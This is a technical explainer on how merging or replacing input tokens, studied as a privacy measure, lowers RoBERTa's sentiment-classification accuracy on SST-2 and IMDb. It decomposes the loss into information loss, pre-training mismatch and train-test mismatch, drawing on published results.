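# How replacing input tokens affects RoBERTa and other fine-tuned encoder classifiers

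## Encoder classifiers, sentiment benchmarks and token replacement

An encoder classifier is a language model that reads a whole text at once, turns it into vectors (lists of numbers) and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. RoBERTa, which Facebook AI released in 2019, is among the best known. Token replacement swaps some of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) for others, often unrelated ones, before the model reads it. One reason to do this is privacy, since whoever runs the classifier never sees the original wording, but it makes the classifier less accurate. In *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation*, Harel, Elboher and Pinter (2024) altered about half the tokens in a collection of short film-review texts, and RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 75%. When they altered the training texts in the same way, it dropped only to 85%.

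Generative models such as GPT have taken over much of language processing since RoBERTa appeared, but encoders are still widely used for routine work. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) list uses that include document retrieval, filtering training data for larger models and reward modelling (scoring outputs in reinforcement learning). They observe that a fine-tuned encoder often matches a much larger generative model on a well-defined task at a fraction of the cost. *TabiBERT* (2025) reports that ModernBERT, the encoder family introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), has versions for clinical notes and that researchers have used it to classify Japanese radiology reports.

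### From text to vectors

Before RoBERTa processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. In an example from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which describes the Google model that RoBERTa builds on, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces, with bytes as the smallest units, so the pieces can spell out any string of characters. RoBERTa has a learned vector for any token that a replacement procedure inserts, and nothing in the input marks that token as a replacement.

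Those vectors sit in the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes, each row holds 768 numbers, and the whole table holds about 38 million. The model looks up the row for each token and adds another learned vector for the token's position in the text. Replacing "joy" with "University" therefore changes the row the model looks up but not the position vector.

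A row in the table is the same wherever the token occurs. Context comes in through attention, the operation at the core of each of the model's layers (12 in the base size, 24 in the large one). For token *i*, a layer computes a weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> for every token *j* in the text, with the weights adding up to one, and forms a new vector

*h*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

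where *v*<sub>j</sub> is a transformed copy of token *j*'s current vector. Several such operations run side by side in each layer, and a small network then processes the result. In an encoder, *j* runs over the whole text, left and right. In a generative model such as GPT it runs only over the token itself and what came before. One foreign token in an encoder's input can thus shift the vectors of all the tokens around it, on both sides, and the shift carries through to the next layer.

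### Pre-training on hidden tokens

The table and the layers get their values during pre-training on raw, unlabeled text. A program selects 15% of the tokens in a text at random and changes most of them, and the model has to predict the original token at each selected position. Devlin and colleagues introduced this procedure, using "my dog is hairy" as their example, and Liu and colleagues kept it for RoBERTa.

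| What the model sees at a selected position | Share of selected tokens | Share of all tokens | Number in a 512-token text | "my dog is hairy" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mask token, a symbol reserved for hidden tokens | 80% | 12% | about 61 | "my dog is", then the mask token |
| a random token from the vocabulary | 10% | 1.5% | about 8 | "my dog is apple" |
| the original token | 10% | 1.5% | about 8 | "my dog is hairy" |

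Some of the tokens selected for prediction are replaced with random tokens or left unchanged because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. A model that made predictions only at mask tokens could ignore all the others. Devlin and colleagues argue that, with this mixture, the encoder cannot identify which tokens it will have to predict or which are random, so it has to keep a contextual representation of every token.

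RoBERTa processes many randomly swapped tokens in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained it on ten times as much text as BERT (160GB against 16GB) and chose new tokens to hide each time a text was repeated. Their longest run took 500,000 steps, each with about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, which works out to around 30 billion random swaps. But only about one token in 67 was swapped, with most of the surrounding text intact, which is far fewer than in a text where every second token is wrong. The swaps also followed no pattern, and the model was trained to predict the original token, which is not its task in fine-tuning.

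Devlin and colleagues pre-trained a version of BERT in which every selected token was replaced with a random one, ten times the usual amount, and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 83.6%, against 84.2% for the standard recipe. The test sentences were unaltered, so the comparison shows that this pre-training slightly lowers BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, but not whether it helps on altered text.

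*ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 80/10/10 split to prepare the input of a helper model, which proposes replacements for the main encoder to detect. The 15% ratio is less settled. Park and colleagues tried ratios from 3% to 50% and found that classification of ordinary text got steadily worse as the ratio rose.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Pre-training produces a model that fills gaps. To make a sentiment classifier out of it, researchers put a special marker at the start of every text and take the final layer's vector for that marker, *h*, as a summary of the whole. In the plainest version, which Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, describe, one new layer turns the summary into a probability for each label *c*:

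*p*(*c* | *h*) = softmax(*Wh*)

Here *W* is a matrix with one row per label, and softmax converts the scores it produces into positive numbers that add up to one. For two labels and the base-size model, *W* has only 1,536 entries. Training on labelled texts adjusts *W* and all the layers beneath it, including the embedding table, to raise the probability of the correct label.

Fine-tuning adjustments are small. Sun and colleagues found that BERT needed a low learning rate, such as 0.00002, on film reviews; at 0.0004, training failed to converge. They were concerned about catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what the model learned before. A few passes over the data at a low rate are enough. The resulting classifier presumably still depends heavily on the token meanings it learned from ordinary text, and replacing tokens disturbs those meanings.

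### SST-2 and IMDb

Harel and colleagues measured accuracy on two long-used collections of English film reviews. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took 11,855 sentences from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, parsed them into 215,154 phrases, and had three people judge the sentiment of each phrase. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, so 6,920 remain for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, gives an average length of 19 words, and *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives a maximum of 53. Researchers often train on the labelled phrases as well as on whole sentences. The version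 in the benchmark collection of Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), *GLUE*, therefore has about 67,000 training examples, many of them fragments of a few words. The large RoBERTa classified 96.4% of the development sentences correctly in 2019.

IMDb, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 full-length reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. All are "highly polar": negative reviews rate the film at most 4 out of 10, and positive ones at least 7. Sun and colleagues counted 292 tokens in the average review and 3,045 in the longest. About 13% of the reviews exceed the 512-token limit of BERT and RoBERTa and have to be shortened. BERT's test error was similar whichever part of the long reviews it read: 5.63% with only the openings, 5.44% with only the endings and 5.42% with some of each. These differences are small partly because only about one review in eight is shortened.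 Long reviews also tend to repeat their verdict. Socher and colleagues had noted that even methods that ignore word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", whereas accuracy on single sentences had stayed below 80% for years. Replacing half the tokens should therefore leave more evidence of sentiment in an IMDb review than in an SST-2 sentence.

Harel and colleagues report average lengths of 12 tokens for SST-2 and 65 for IMDb. The inclusion of phrases would account for the SST-2 figure. But the IMDb figure is less than a quarter of other counts, such as the 298 in *DCT-Former* (2022). That gap is too wide to come from different tokenizers, so they may have shortened the reviews. They mention the IMDb figure while discussing attempts to reconstruct hidden text, and it may apply only there. It is therefore unclear whether their IMDb accuracies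 come from full reviews or short extracts, which matters when comparing the two datasets.

SST-2 and IMDb each have two labels in about equal numbers (exactly equal in IMDb), so guessing gets about 50% right and 75% accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. At about 95% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is roughly 0.5 percentage points on the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences and 0.14 on the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, so a one-point difference on SST-2 could easily be due to chance.

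### Altering the test texts alone, or the training texts too

A replacement rule specifies which tokens change and what replaces them. Harel and colleagues' simplest rule randomly divides the vocabulary into pairs and uses one token from each pair to represent both. In their example, the SST-2 phrase "no apparent joy" becomes "his buffers University".

Under test-only replacement (labelled TEST), the classifier is fine-tuned on ordinary text, including "no apparent joy" and thousands of phrases like it, and then has to label "his buffers University". Someone who sends disguised text to a ready-made online service is in this position. Under train-and-test replacement (labelled ALL), the same rule also alters the fine-tuning texts, so the classifier receives "his buffers University" as an example of a negative phrase. Because the rule is fixed, "joy" becomes "University" everywhere, and fine-tuning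 could link "University" to favourable reviews, even though the word now also stands for itself. Pre-training uses ordinary text in both conditions.

### Other problems that go by the name of robustness

Harel and colleagues describe the classifier's input under test-only replacement as out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data did not contain input of that kind. Whether text is out-of-distribution depends on which training data it is compared with. Under train-and-test replacement, the altered text is in-distribution for fine-tuning but still unlike almost everything in the pre-training data.

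More often, researchers use the term for a change of domain, as when a classifier learns from film reviews and then has to label restaurant reviews. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, and vice versa. It also trained and tested models on reviews of different types of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese), and the accuracy of BERT-like models barely changed between them. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned 19 models and found 14 pairings of training and test data on which some model with over 90% accuracy in its own domain lost at most three points in the new one. On the Japanese radiology reports, however, ModernBERT matched BERT on familiar data but did worse on reports from an external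 source, according to *TabiBERT*. A new domain brings new topics and vocabulary, but the sentences stay grammatical and words like "terrible" keep their meaning, so good results there are weak evidence about text with foreign tokens in it.

Adversarial attacks are more similar to the random pairing rule, since they can also swap words. Gupta and colleagues explain that attack programs such as TextFooler keep editing a text until the classifier's prediction changes, while trying to make the edits imperceptible. If the edits work as intended, a human reader still sees the original sentiment, so the new prediction is the classifier's mistake. Substitutions under the random pairing rule don't depend on the classifier or on sentiment, so the resulting accuracy is an average over harmless and harmful swaps, whereas an attack searches for the worst case. Some of the errors under random pairing are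 ones that any reader would make, because text such as "his buffers University" doesn't show whether the reviewer enjoyed the film.

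## Accuracy on SST-2 and IMDb when tokens are merged with unrelated ones

Harel and colleagues wanted to let people use a remote classifier without revealing their text to its operator or an eavesdropper. They assumed that users cannot access the model's internals and so can disguise their text only by changing the tokens they send.

### Four ways of merging tokens

A program splits the tokenizer's entire vocabulary into pairs or triplets of tokens and picks one member of each group as its representative. It then writes every token in a text as the representative of its group. If *g*(*t*) is the group that contains token *t*, and *r*(*g*) is the representative of group *g*, each token changes as follows:

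*t* → *r*(*g*(*t*))

Merging replaces each token with its group's representative. With pairs, about 25,000 of RoBERTa's roughly 50,000 tokens remain in use, and with triplets about 17,000. Nobody can recover the original text with certainty, because each token in the altered text could stand for any member of its group. A text of 12 tokens, the average that Harel and colleagues give for SST-2, has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible originals with pairs and 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 with triplets.

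They tested four variants:

- Random pairs ("2-Random" in the paper). Both the pairs and their representatives are random.
- Random triplets ("3-Random"). The procedure is the same, with groups of three.
- Frequent representatives ("High-freq"). The program ranks all *V* tokens by how often they occur in a corpus such as Wikipedia. It pairs the token at rank *k* with the one at rank *k* + *V*/2, so the most common token of all gets a partner from just past the middle of the list. The more common token represents both.
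- Rare representatives ("Low-freq"). The pairs are the same as with frequent representatives, but the rarer token represents both.

These variants leave very different amounts of text unchanged. The unchanged share of a dataset is the sum of *p*(*t*) over all the representatives, where *p*(*t*) is the proportion of the dataset's tokens that are *t*. With random pairs, each token has a 50% chance of being a representative, so the expected unchanged share is 50%. With random triplets, it is 33%. With frequent representatives, the more common half of the vocabulary stays unchanged, which accounts for nearly all of the dataset's tokens. With rare representatives, only the remaining tokens stay unchanged.

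Suppose a vocabulary consists of "the", "film", "is", "good", "dull" and "inept", ordered from most to least common. The two frequency-based variants then pair "the" with "good", "film" with "dull" and "is" with "inept". The random groups in this table are one possible draw.

| Variant | Groups, representative first | "the film is good" becomes | "the film is dull" becomes | Unchanged tokens (of 8) |
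|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | the + dull; good + film; inept + is | the good inept good | the good inept the | 3 |
| Random triplets | good + the + inept; is + film + dull | good is is good | good is is is | 3 |
| Frequent representatives | the + good; film + dull; is + inept | the film is the | the film is film | 6 |
| Rare representatives | good + the; dull + film; inept + is | good dull inept good | good dull inept dull | 2 |

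Frequent representatives leave six of the eight tokens unchanged but replace the two that express the verdict. Rare representatives put "good" at the start of both sentences, including the unfavourable one, because "good" now also stands for "the". The last two rows of the table still contain the same information, because swapping each representative for its partner turns "the film is film" into "good dull inept dull". The two sentences remain different in all four rows, so a classifier trained on altered text could still learn to tell them apart. They would become identical only if "good" and "dull" fell into the same group, and a random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is very unlikely to put two particular words together.

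Merging tokens in random pairs turned "no apparent joy" into "his buffers University". All three tokens changed, which happens to about one in eight three-token phrases. The phrase stayed the same when frequent tokens were the representatives, because "no", "apparent" and "joy" are all in the more common half of the vocabulary. Using rare tokens as representatives would therefore have replaced all three.

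### The scores

The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy for every variant when Harel and colleagues altered only the test texts and when they also altered the fine-tuning texts. Drops are in percentage points from the accuracy on ordinary text. The last column shows the extra loss from fine-tuning on ordinary text, which is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Variant | Unchanged share | Test-only accuracy | Drop | Train-and-test accuracy | Drop | Extra loss under test-only |
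|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary text | 100% | 94.5% | – | 94.5% | – | – |
| SST-2 | Frequent representatives | 93% | 90% | 4.5 | 91% | 3.5 | 1 |
| SST-2 | Random pairs | 51% | 75% | 19.5 | 85% | 9.5 | 10 |
| SST-2 | Random triplets | 34% | 62% | 32.5 | 80% | 14.5 | 18 |
| SST-2 | Rare representatives | 7% | 60% | 34.5 | 78% | 16.5 | 18 |
| IMDb | Ordinary text | 100% | 95% | – | 95% | – | – |
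| IMDb | Frequent representatives | 94% | 93% | 2 | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| IMDb | Random pairs | 50% | 75% | 20 | 90% | 5 | 15 |
| IMDb | Random triplets | 32% | 68% | 27 | 85% | 10 | 17 |
| IMDb | Rare representatives | 6% | 60% | 35 | 80% | 15 | 20 |

The following table gives accuracy in points above 50%, because guessing gets about half of the texts right. Always choosing the more common label would score 50.9% on the SST-2 development set, based on the label split in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The brackets show the proportion of RoBERTa's original lead over guessing (44.5 points on SST-2, 45 on IMDb) that remains.

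| Variant | SST-2, test-only | SST-2, train-and-test | IMDb, test-only | IMDb, train-and-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent representatives | 40 (90%) | 41 (92%) | 43 (96%) | 44 (98%) |
| Random pairs | 25 (56%) | 35 (79%) | 25 (56%) | 40 (89%) |
| Random triplets | 12 (27%) | 30 (67%) | 18 (40%) | 35 (78%) |
| Rare representatives | 10 (22%) | 28 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 30 (67%) |

A classifier that labeled a proportion *q* of the texts correctly and guessed the rest at random would have an accuracy of *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 text corresponds to a *q* of 89%. This falls to 20% when rare representatives are used only in the test texts.

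### Fewer intact tokens, lower accuracy

In all four sets of results, accuracy falls whenever the unchanged share falls. Harel and colleagues also describe this relationship and say it is much stronger when only the test texts change. The extra loss is one point on both datasets with frequent representatives, but reaches 18 points on SST-2 and 20 on IMDb with rare ones. They attribute the extra loss to out-of-distribution input, in addition to the effect of the information that merging removes.

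On SST-2, accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the share of tokens altered. Under test-only replacement, frequent representatives alter only 7% of the tokens, less than one in an average text of 12, but lower accuracy by 4.5 points. This is about 0.6 points for each percent of tokens altered, against 0.4 for random pairs. The tokens that frequent representatives alter all come from the rarer half of the vocabulary, which presumably includes many of the more colourful words of praise and blame. Going from random triplets to rare representatives raises the altered share from 66% to 93% but lowers accuracy by only two more points. RoBERTa was by then just 12 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little further to fall. On IMDb, the test-only drop is closer to proportional, between 0.3 and 0.4 points for each percent of tokens altered.

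When tokens were replaced in both the training and test texts, losing half of them to random pairs lowered accuracy by 5 points on IMDb and 9.5 on SST-2, as one would expect given that IMDb reviews are longer. But when only the test texts changed, RoBERTa scored 75% on both datasets with random pairs, so any additional evidence of sentiment in the longer texts did not help a classifier trained only on ordinary English. It helped somewhat with random triplets, where RoBERTa scored 68% on IMDb and 62% on SST-2.

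The share of unchanged tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the four variants also differ in other ways. Random triplets merge more tokens into each representative than random pairs do. Frequent representatives fill the altered positions with common words, while rare representatives fill them with words that were rare in RoBERTa's pre-training data. The frequent and rare variants use the same pairs and so preserve the same information, yet their train-and-test accuracies differ by 13 points on SST-2 and 14 on IMDb. Comparing only these four variants can't isolate the effect of the share of altered tokens.

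Later work on other models did vary the share of altered tokens separately. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave five generative models science questions, common-sense questions and reading-comprehension passages. They replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in the editable part of each prompt, in six steps and always with function words (such as "the" or "of"). Accuracy fell at each step. Generative models answering questions differ greatly from RoBERTa labelling film reviews, but the result makes it more likely that the share of altered tokens itself affects accuracy.

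Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) provide a closer comparison for the worst train-and-test scores. In *Oolong*, a study of what makes it hard to transfer a model to a new language, they fine-tuned and tested RoBERTa on English in which each word was replaced by another, one-to-one, so no two words merged. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94% to 79% with swapped tokens and to 75% with swapped words. Harel and colleagues' 78% with rare representatives, where 93% of tokens changed, is in the same range, so a loss of this size doesn't depend on merging.

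### What an attacker can recover

Harel and colleagues find it remarkable that frequent representatives reduce accuracy by only one or two points on IMDb and less than five on SST-2. However, this variant hides the text poorly because it leaves more than nine in ten tokens unchanged. They also tested all the variants against an attacker who has obtained the list of groups. The attack rebuilds the text from left to right. At each position, it tries every member of the group that the visible token represents, uses a generative language model to estimate how probable each resulting sequence is as English, and drops the least probable ones.

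| Variant | Original among the attacker's top five guesses, SST-2 | Same, IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 97% | 59% |
| Random triplets | 92% | 53% |
| Frequent representatives | 98% | 72% |

Rare representatives would give the same results as frequent ones, because the attack considers both members of each pair regardless of which one is visible. The attack does worse on IMDb, which Harel and colleagues attribute to the longer texts.

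Random pairs replaced half the tokens in SST-2, but anyone with the list of pairs and a good model of English could nearly always recover the original wording. This is bad for privacy, and it also shows that the texts RoBERTa had to classify still contained most of the original information. RoBERTa did not have the list, and its accuracy fell by almost 20 points under test-only replacement.

### A fixed rule is not random noise

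Because the groups never change, a classifier fine-tuned on altered texts can learn what each representative now tends to mean. The train-and-test scores are therefore probably higher than they would be if a program had drawn a new replacement for each occurrence of a word. Errors from typing or speech recognition are much less regular, if they are regular at all.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, measured this difference on SST-2, though in generative models without fine-tuning that learned from 20 labelled examples in the prompt. They selected half the vocabulary for replacement, leaving punctuation unchanged, and compared two procedures. One always replaced each selected token with the same other token, and no two tokens shared a substitute. The other drew a random substitute at every occurrence, so "school" could become one word in the first example and a different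 word in the next.

| Model | Fresh random substitutes | Fixed substitutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58.3% | 63.1% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69.0% | 73.5% | 4.5 |
| OLMo (7B) | 67.7% | 72.7% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.5% | 74.2% | 3.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant. On a second sentiment dataset, of Amazon reviews, the advantage of fixed substitutes for Llama grew from 4.7 points with five examples in the prompt to 10.1 with fifty. Fine-tuning on SST-2 uses about 67,000 examples, so RoBERTa had far more opportunity to learn a fixed rule than these models did. Harel and colleagues did not compare merging with fresh noise, so we don't know how much of RoBERTa's train-and-test accuracy depends on learning such a rule.

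The fixed rule should matter much less when tokens are replaced only at test time, since RoBERTa has no altered examples to learn it from. The only regularity left is that a word repeated within a review changes the same way each time.

### How precise the numbers are

All sixteen accuracies on altered text are whole numbers, which suggests rounding. If each is correct to within half a point, the one-point extra loss with frequent representatives could be anything from zero to two points. The SST-2 accuracies also have sampling error. The benchmark version hides its test labels, so researchers usually measure accuracy on the 872 development sentences, as Wu and colleagues did. If Harel and colleagues did the same, one point is about nine sentences, and a 90% score has a standard error of about one point.

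Harel and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. Fine-tuning starts from random values in the new output layer and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different classifiers. Liu and colleagues therefore reported the median of five runs in several of their comparisons. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment three times. Their standard deviation on SST-2 was below half a point for ordinary text, but one point after they swapped tokens and two after they swapped words, so fine-tuning seems to become less stable on altered text. Harel and colleagues' other experiment, which replaces tokens with similar ones, shows a small sign of the same thing. The same set-up appears in two tables, with a test-only accuracy on SST-2 of 85% in one and 86% in the other.

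The results of random merging also vary with the draw. One draw might preserve "bad", "boring" and "wonderful", while another might replace all three. A few very common tokens make up a large part of any English text, so the share of text left unchanged depends partly on whether words like "the" become representatives. Harel and colleagues don't state how many draws they made. This doesn't cast doubt on the larger differences, such as the 10 to 20 points of extra loss under random merging and rare representatives. But it would be unwise to read anything into the two-point difference between random triplets and rare representatives on SST-2, or to conclude that frequent representatives do more harm to a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary SST-2 text than to one fine-tuned on altered text.

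The range of conditions is also narrow. No variant alters between 7% and 49% of the tokens, where many real cases of corrupted text would fall. RoBERTa is the only model that Harel and colleagues tested with merging. They don't give its size, but its 94.5% accuracy on ordinary SST-2 text is about two points below the large version's score, which suggests they used the base version. A follow-up paper, *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (Harel, Gilboa and Pinter, 2025), tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2.5 on SST-2, but it left out merging and replaced words with similar ones in the test texts only, without any fine-tuning.

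## Why altering only the test texts costs more

Subtraction can partly separate the two causes that Harel and colleagues name for the test-only loss, missing information and unfamiliar input. Let *C* be RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text, *B* its train-and-test accuracy and *T* its test-only accuracy. Then

*C* − *T* = (*C* − *B*) + (*B* − *T*)

The classifiers behind *B* and *T* both label altered test texts and differ only in their fine-tuning texts. *B* − *T* therefore measures the loss from train-test mismatch, where the test texts are altered but the fine-tuning texts are not. *C* − *B* is the loss that remains after fine-tuning on altered text. It occurs because some evidence about the label is no longer in the text (information loss) and because tokens no longer carry the meanings that RoBERTa learned in pre-training (pre-training mismatch).

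| Variant | SST-2: (*C* − *B*) + (*B* − *T*) | Train-test mismatch as share of the loss | IMDb: (*C* − *B*) + (*B* − *T*) | Train-test mismatch as share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent representatives | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 22% | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% |
| Random pairs | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 51% | 5 + 15 = 20 | 75% |
| Random triplets | 14.5 + 18 = 32.5 | 55% | 10 + 17 = 27 | 63% |
| Rare representatives | 16.5 + 18 = 34.5 | 52% | 15 + 20 = 35 | 57% |

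Train-test mismatch accounts for just over half of the loss on SST-2 and a larger share on IMDb. This excludes frequent representatives, where the shares rest on a single rounded point. The shares for triplets and rare representatives may be too low, because *T* is already close to chance.

*B* − *T* doesn't have to be positive, because a classifier can also learn less from altered training texts. With some kinds of alteration, replacing tokens only in the test texts is no worse.

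### How a merged token misleads a classifier

A hypothetical classifier, much simpler than RoBERTa, shows where the mismatch comes from. It scores every word and labels a review favourable if the scores total more than zero. It has learned from ordinary reviews to score "great" as +3, "dull" as −2, and the other words below, including "table", as 0. A merging rule then pairs "great" with "table".

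| Review | Ordinary text | "table" represents both, old scores | "great" represents both, old scores | Either word represents both, relearned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a great film" (favourable) | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| "a dull film about a table" (unfavourable) | −2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

If the rule rewrites "great" as "table", the favourable review loses its only evidence and scores zero, so the classifier has no basis for choosing a label. Rewriting "table" as "great" adds false evidence, which outweighs "dull" and turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Both problems arise because the classifier still uses the old scores, which were set when the shared token had only one meaning.

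Fine-tuning on merged text gives the shared token a new score, roughly the average of the two old scores weighted by how often each word occurs. If "great" and "table" are equally common, the average is 1.5, and the classifier again classifies both reviews correctly.

The retrained classifier's margins are narrower, though. Suppose "slow" has a score of −1. The unfavourable review "a slow film about a table" scored −1 before merging and now scores +0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong even after retraining. Merging has removed information that a model that only adds up word scores can't recover. RoBERTa also reads the context, and "about a" is a strong hint that the next word is "table". The attacker with the list of pairs relied on the same kind of hint.

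The relearned scores are the same whichever word represents the pair, because the invented classifier learns them only from the merged reviews. The choice of word does affect RoBERTa, which was trained on many uses of both words before fine-tuning.

### Two rules that keep the same information

Two of Harel and colleagues' variants differ only in spelling. Both use the same token pairs, but one represents each pair by its more frequent token and the other by its rarer token. Swapping every representative for its partner therefore converts either version of a text into the other. The published shares of unchanged tokens are consistent with this, since the two variants' shares add up to exactly 100% on both datasets.

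Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much a text *X* reduces uncertainty about its label *Y*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state a basic rule about it, the data processing inequality. For any function *t*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Processing a text can't add information about its label. Let *F* be a text with frequent representatives and *R* the same text with rare ones. One function converts *F* into *R* and another converts *R* back into *F*, so both versions contain the same amount of information about the label. The best possible classifier would also be equally accurate on both, since it could convert one into the other before choosing a label.

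RoBERTa's train-and-test accuracy was lower with rare representatives than with frequent ones, by 13 points on SST-2 and 14 on IMDb. Pre-training is the remaining explanation for these gaps. Information loss can't explain them, and neither can train-test mismatch, because in each case the same rule altered the training and test texts. For a network that started from random values, neither version should be easier to learn, since the rows for "the" and for its rare partner would both be random numbers. In RoBERTa, the row for "the" already has a suitable meaning. Nearly all the visible tokens mean what they meant in pre-training when the representatives are frequent, but hardly any do when they are rare.

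This puts a limit on information loss. Call it *L*, and let *P* be the pre-training mismatch, both in percentage points. *L* is the same for both variants, so on SST-2

*L* + *P*<sub>frequent</sub> = 3.5 and *L* + *P*<sub>rare</sub> = 16.5

If neither component is negative, *L* is at most 3.5 points and *P*<sub>rare</sub> is at least 13. On IMDb, *L* is at most 1 point and *P*<sub>rare</sub> at least 14. The test-only loss with rare representatives then has three parts:

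| Dataset | Information loss | Pre-training mismatch | Train-test mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0 to 3.5 | 13 to 16.5 | 18 | 34.5 |
| IMDb | 0 to 1 | 14 to 15 | 20 | 35 |

On these figures, at least 90% of the accuracy loss on SST-2, and 97% on IMDb, occurs because RoBERTa handles the altered text poorly rather than because the text no longer reveals the sentiment. This is an inference from Harel and colleagues' definitions and published accuracies, not an argument they make.

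The 13- and 14-point gaps are much too large to be sampling error, but the upper limits on information loss are less certain. If Harel and colleagues used the 872 development sentences of SST-2, sampling error alone could raise the limit there from 3.5 to about 6 points. Rounding could raise the IMDb limit from 1 point to 2, and the missing error bars add uncertainty. Pre-training mismatch could also be negative. Merging leaves fewer distinct tokens, so each occurs in more training examples, which might make fine-tuning slightly easier. Information loss could then exceed these limits.

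The limits apply only to this pairing, in which every common token shares a representative with a rarer one. Random pairing sometimes merges two common words, such as "not" and "very", and may lose more information. Harel and colleagues' figures are not enough to repeat the calculation for random pairs or triplets.

### Information that a model can't use

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for information that is present but hard to extract. Let *V* be the set of models available for a task. The usable information in a text is

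*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average error that any model in *V* can reach when it reads the text, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the lowest it can reach without the text. The error on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

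*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) illustrates the idea with an encrypted sentence. Encryption doesn't change the sentence's mutual information with its sentiment label, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it makes the sentiment much harder for an ordinary model to predict. Text with rare representatives is, in effect, text with frequent representatives encrypted with a simple substitution cipher.

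The analogy is inexact because fine-tuning can change RoBERTa's embedding table. Swapping the rows for each pair of tokens would make RoBERTa process rare representatives exactly as it now processes frequent ones, so the architecture can handle either version equally well. But fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained values and makes only a few passes over the data at a low learning rate, so it would have difficulty reaching the swapped table.

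Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information by fine-tuning a model and testing it on held-out examples, and they assume that the training and held-out examples come from the same distribution. Altering only the test texts breaks that assumption, so usable information can describe the loss *C* − *B* but not the train-test mismatch.

### Shuffling the vocabulary

The token-swap experiment in *Oolong* measures pre-training mismatch directly because it destroys no information. Wu and colleagues shuffled the rows of RoBERTa's embedding table, so that each token received another token's vector, and then fine-tuned and tested the model on all nine GLUE tasks. In another condition, they put the words of each text in random order, which destroys information but leaves every token with its own vector. They also tried to repair the damage from shuffling the embedding table by continuing RoBERTa's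 pre-training on 15 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with the table still shuffled, before fine-tuning.

| Task | Ordinary | Shuffled vocabulary | Shuffled, with further pre-training | Random word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither?) | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
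| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all nine tasks | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The scores for STS-B and CoLA are correlations, where zero means the predictions are unrelated to the right answers. The other single-task scores shown are accuracies.

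The 15 points lost on SST-2 fall within the 13 to 16.5 calculated above for rare representatives. This agreement between two separate experiments makes it more credible that most of the loss *C* − *B* under rare representatives comes from pre-training mismatch.

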